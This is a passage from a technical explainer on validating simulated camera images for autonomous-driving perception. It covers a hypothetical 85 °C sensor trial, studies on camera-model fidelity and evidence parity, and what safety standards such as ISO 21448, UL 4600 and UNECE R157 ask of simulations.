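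To detect this, an engineer can compare which parts of each image the detector relied on, although the explanation method only estimates this. Even if the detector relied on the same parts of both images, its output may be wrong, since it can miss a pedestrian for the same reason in both.

### One camera at 25 and 85 °C

A trial of the hot-sensor model could combine all four checks. The engineer puts the camera in a climate chamber and films through its window a mannequin in a dark coat on a dimly lit stage. Only the camera heats up, so the scene stays the same. The engineer records the mannequin in 400 positions at 25 °C, waits until the sensor is stable at 85 °C, and records the same positions again with the same exposure. A final series at 25 °C shows whether anything besides the temperature has changed.

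To make the simulated hot images, a program adds the modelled effects of heat to the cool RAW images. This tests the camera model without errors from computer graphics. Suppose the detector finds the mannequin in 368 of the cool images, 332 of the real hot ones and 348 of the simulated hot ones. Heat then lowers the detection rate by 9 percentage points, but the model predicts a drop of only 5. This table compares the real and simulated hot images position by position.

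| | Found in the real hot image | Missed in the real hot image |
|---|---|---|
| Found in the simulated hot image | 310 | 38 |
| Missed in the simulated hot image | 22 | 30 |

The simulation missed 38 of the 68 real failures, which creates false confidence, and produced 22 false alarms. Its overall failure rate was 4 percentage points lower than the real one, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2 to 7.8. The model is therefore probably too mild, but the trial is too small to show by how much.

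Random noise causes some of the disagreement. If two series of real hot images disagree in 40 positions, even a perfect model would disagree with either series in about 40. The engineer therefore needs at least two real series, and ideally several cameras of the same type.

The trial can also help locate the error. The engineer covers the lens, records frames at 85 °C and uses them in place of the modelled dark signal. If the simulated losses then match the real ones, the dark-signal model was probably at fault. If not, a shift in focus is a plausible cause. The engineer can also compare the evidence for the 310 positions where both detections succeed.

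### Which parts of the camera model matter

In *Camera simulation for robot simulation*, Elmquist, Serban and Negrut (2022) measured how much each part of a camera model affects a network's results. They filmed red and green cones in an indoor laboratory with the camera of a one-sixth-scale vehicle, and built a virtual copy of the room. Starting from a baseline simulation, they changed one feature at a time, such as lens distortion, noise, colour reconstruction, white balance, lighting or floor reflections. They trained a YOLOv5 Nano detector on each version and on the real images. To compare two sets of images, they measured how differently a detector performed on groups of images with similar content.

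Lens distortion mattered most in tests of the detector trained on real images. Its results on simulated images became much less realistic when a pinhole camera without distortion replaced the calibrated lens model, probably because the cones near the edges of the image changed shape. A simpler distortion model worked about as well as the calibrated one.

White balance mattered most for training. The real camera's images had a colour cast, which the baseline simulation reproduced. A detector trained on simulated images with correct colours performed very differently on real images than on simulated ones. For detectors trained on the other versions of the simulation, the difference was 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Elmquist and colleagues consider too large to inspire confidence in a detector trained in simulation.

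A repeat of the study used networks that label every pixel, with real street scenes from Cityscapes and rendered ones from the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Colour and distortion again mattered more than noise. Matching the white balance of the game images to Cityscapes made them slightly better for testing a network trained on real images but worse for training a new one. A simulation that suits one purpose may therefore be less suitable for the other.

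EPE-GAN, a learned generator that makes rendered scenes look more like photographs, brought the simulation closer to reality than any of the camera changes did. The appearance of the virtual world therefore seems to matter more than fine details of the camera, at least under ordinary conditions.

The result for noise does not apply to a hot sensor at night. Elmquist and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range to finished images. In the earlier sensor example, a pixel with 100 photoelectrons has an SNR of 7.0 at 85 °C. If the camera brightens this pixel to mid-grey and applies a tone curve with an exponent of 1/2.2, the pixel's noise before any denoising is about 3.3% of the range, more than three times the level they tested. Darker parts of the street would be noisier.

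### Fitting the simulated camera to real images

If the camera model is too idealised, an engineer can adjust its parameters to match real images. *Sensor Transfer* (2018) did this for object detection and reports that the learned effects narrowed the gap between synthetic training images and images of real city streets.

In *Optimized Data Synthesis for DNN Training and Validation by Sensor Artifact Simulation*, Hagn and Grau (2022) added chromatic aberration, blur and Gaussian noise to rendered street images, then set the exposure and applied a tone curve. They estimated the noise from about 10 Cityscapes images with evenly coloured areas, and the chromatic aberration from 10 images with traffic signs near the edge. They then trained DeepLabV3+, a network that labels every pixel, on the altered images and tested it on 500 real Cityscapes images.

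The remaining gap was measured with the earth mover's distance (EMD). A network trained on synthetic images and one trained on real images process the same real images. Each network's intersection-over-union (IoU) scores are sorted from highest to lowest, and the EMD is the average difference between scores of equal rank. If one network scores 80, 70 and 60% on three images and the other scores 70, 50 and 30%, the differences are 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, and the EMD is 20 points.

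The fitted camera effects reduced the EMD from 32.67 to 26.48 and raised the mean IoU from 40.36% to 47.63%. (The abstract gives the final EMD as 27.48, but the stated reduction of 6.19 agrees with 26.48.) However, about four fifths of the original EMD remained.

The automatic fitting hardly changed most of the measured starting values. The noise setting, for example, went from 3 to 3.0000005. Hagn and Grau take this as a sign that the measurements were a good first choice. It could also mean that the fitting program took steps too small to find better values. When the program started from random values, it needed more than 22 rounds instead of six and ended with a lower mean IoU.

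The fitted images also had a lower EMD to every other dataset in the comparison. This is useful evidence because the main result used the same 500 Cityscapes images that the program had used to tune the parameters. The Fréchet inception distance, a common measure of how similar two sets of images are, improved for only four of seven datasets, so an engineer who relied on it could have rejected a helpful change.

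The experiment shows that a more realistic camera model produces better training images, but not whether the model predicts the effect of a fault. All the Cityscapes images come from cameras working normally, so a noise setting fitted to them contains no information about how noise grows at 85 °C.

### The same output from different evidence

Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, tested whether a network that gives similar outputs for a real image and its synthetic version used the same parts of both. They trained ten diffusion generators to produce synthetic versions of KITTI street scenes in the style of Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy of KITTI. They ran three fixed perception systems on 96 matched pairs of real and synthetic images. One predicts the steering angle, one marks the drivable area, and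 one marks lane lines.

To find which pixels an output depends on most, a program changes the image as little as possible until the output shifts by about 0.1. It treats the pixels that change most as the most important. It then averages the changes over a grid of 16 by 16 cells. The mean squared difference between the grids for the real and synthetic images measures how much the important areas differ.

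If similar outputs always came from similar evidence, this distance would fall steadily as the outputs became more alike, giving a rank correlation close to −1. The table shows Safaei and colleagues' results.

| System | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | +0.22 | +0.10 to +0.34 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 |
| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to +0.02 |

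The relationship was weak for all three systems, and for steering it was the opposite of what was expected. On 60 pairs from two further scenes, all three correlations were close to zero. In most cases, similar appearance was no better a guide. The main exception was the drivable area in those two scenes, where images closer to their rendered targets tended to preserve the evidence (a correlation of −0.41).

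A weak correlation could also mean that the measure of evidence doesn't work, so the group tested it on a known case. They trained one copy of the steering network to read the steering angle from a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 images, both copies agreed equally well with the original network. But the distance in evidence was 2.1 times as large for the copy that used the patch, and its decisive pixels were concentrated in the patch. So the measure can detect a wrong reason that doesn't show in the output, at least for steering. A similar test did not work for the other two systems.

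The results still call for caution. A second explanation method agreed well with the first for the drivable area (a correlation of 0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). A measure with a lot of random error correlates weakly with everything, so the true relationship between outputs and evidence may be stronger than the table suggests. Many of the outputs also differed considerably between real and synthetic images. With the basic generator, the drivable areas in the two had an average IoU of only 0.38.

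The study did not test sensor corner cases, and none of its systems detects objects. Its method could be adapted to the hot-camera trial by using the detector's confidence score for a pedestrian as the output. The calculation takes about one second per image and system on a graphics processor, so it would add little computing time. Safaei and colleagues recommend using it to flag suspicious pairs for inspection, but do not regard a good result as proof of safety.

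### How other studies check their simulations

Lambertenghi and colleagues' review of the reality gap covers 235 peer-reviewed studies, selected from 4,195 publications. Camera perception was the most common single subject, with 56 studies. Of the 179 studies that tried to reduce the gap, only six did so by modelling the camera sensor, compared with 14 for lidar. Two more modelled cameras together with lidar and radar. Many more studies used learned methods to generate or alter images.

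Of the 235 studies, 132 make a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, and 16 contain no substantive evaluation. Only 61 report more than one kind of measure, such as both perception accuracy and driving behaviour. A study needs both to show whether more realistic images lead to more realistic test results.

Comparisons of simulation with reality often use recordings as the real data. Recordings are enough to test a detector on single images, but they cannot show how a car would have reacted to a missed pedestrian. The review's counts show how often researchers use a method, not how well it works. Its search covered only English-language publications since 2018 whose titles, abstracts or keywords mention both automated driving and the relation between simulation and reality. It may have missed unpublished tests by manufacturers and camera studies that use other terms.

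### Models used where they are least tested

Engineers need simulation most for conditions that are hard to record, but these conditions also have the least data for checking the simulation. A model can match every available measurement and still be wrong under more extreme conditions. The table uses the earlier sensor example, again with 100 photoelectrons, and varies the temperature rise that doubles the dark current.

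| Doubling interval | Dark electrons at 55 °C | SNR at 55 °C | Dark electrons at 85 °C | SNR at 85 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 °C | 7.8 | 9.5 | 152 | 6.2 |
| 7.5 °C | 6.4 | 9.5 | 102 | 7.0 |
| 8.0 °C | 5.4 | 9.6 | 72 | 7.5 |

The three models would be hard to tell apart with a detector test at 55 °C, but at 85 °C the most pessimistic model adds more than twice as many dark electrons as the most optimistic.

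The best reply to this objection is to measure the camera at the extreme temperature. It is hard to record traffic with a camera at 85 °C, but not hard to test a covered camera at that temperature in a climate chamber. An engineer can also test how well the model extrapolates by fitting it to measurements up to 70 °C and comparing its prediction for 85 °C with the measured result. If that prediction fails, the model should not be used to predict results at 100 °C. Ageing is harder to check, because a laboratory can speed it up but cannot reproduce 15 years on the road in a few weeks.

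An engineer can carry any remaining uncertainty through to the final result by running the detector with every plausible doubling interval, not just the most likely one. If the detector misses 11% of pedestrians with the most optimistic value and 18% with the most pessimistic, the engineer should report that range and combine it with the uncertainty about how often the condition occurs. But varying a parameter cannot reveal an effect that the model leaves out. If heat also shifts the focus, for example, the true miss rate may lie outside the range.

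Follow-up tests with a real camera can reveal effects missing from the simulation, but only if they include conditions where the detector succeeded in simulation. Suppose the detector fails in 200 of 10,000 simulated conditions. An engineer recreates 50 of those 200 conditions with a real camera, and the detector fails again in 40. The engineer also recreates 50 of the conditions where the detector succeeded, and it fails in one. This suggests about 160 real failures among the 200 simulated failures, and about 196 among the 9,800 simulated successes. The real failure rate would then be about 3.6% instead of 2%, and the simulation would have missed more than half of the real failures.

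The second figure is very uncertain because it rests on one failure in 50 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate among simulated successes runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, or from about 5 to 1,040 of the 9,800 conditions. Retesting only the simulated failures, as engineers tend to do, would have confirmed 80% of them but revealed none of the failures among the simulated successes.

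### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning hazards that arise without a broken part. It calls for developers to identify the conditions that trigger such hazards, evaluate known dangerous scenarios and search for unknown ones. It applies to a detector that misses pedestrians because the sensor is hot but still within its specified range, while a broken readout circuit falls under ISO 26262, the standard for electrical and electronic faults. Generated corner cases can help developers search for unknown scenarios, but developers still have to justify relying on the simulation.

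ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends this work to systems that contain artificial intelligence. It is a publicly available specification, which is less established than a full ISO standard. It calls for a reasoned safety argument and includes the data used for training and testing as part of the evidence. For a set of simulated hot images, the developer would have to explain which real conditions the images represent and what evidence supports this.

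UL 4600 is an American standard for products that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that links each safety claim to evidence. It does not prescribe particular road tests or a pass mark for a detector. A simulated failure rate can support a claim, but the safety case must also include evidence that the simulation is valid for that purpose. The hot-camera trial would provide some of that evidence.

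IEEE 2020 defines ways to measure the image quality of automotive cameras, including the flicker measures described earlier. These measurements are useful for checking components and images, but they do not show whether a particular detector will find a pedestrian.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) sets rules for approving vehicles. Its Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, allows manufacturers to use simulation, particularly for scenarios that are hard to test on a track or a road. They must show what the simulation covers, that it is valid for the given scenario, and how its results correlate with physical tests. Under UNECE's wider guidelines for automated driving, a simulation's credibility depends on its capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose.

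These documents leave the manufacturer and the assessor to decide how closely a simulated hot image must match a real one. The engineer should therefore set the tolerance before the trial, for example a difference of at most 2 percentage points in missed pedestrians. With 400 positions and as much disagreement as in the invented trial, the confidence interval extends almost 4 points either way, which is too wide to confirm a 2-point tolerance. Narrowing it to 1 point either way would take about 5,700 positions.
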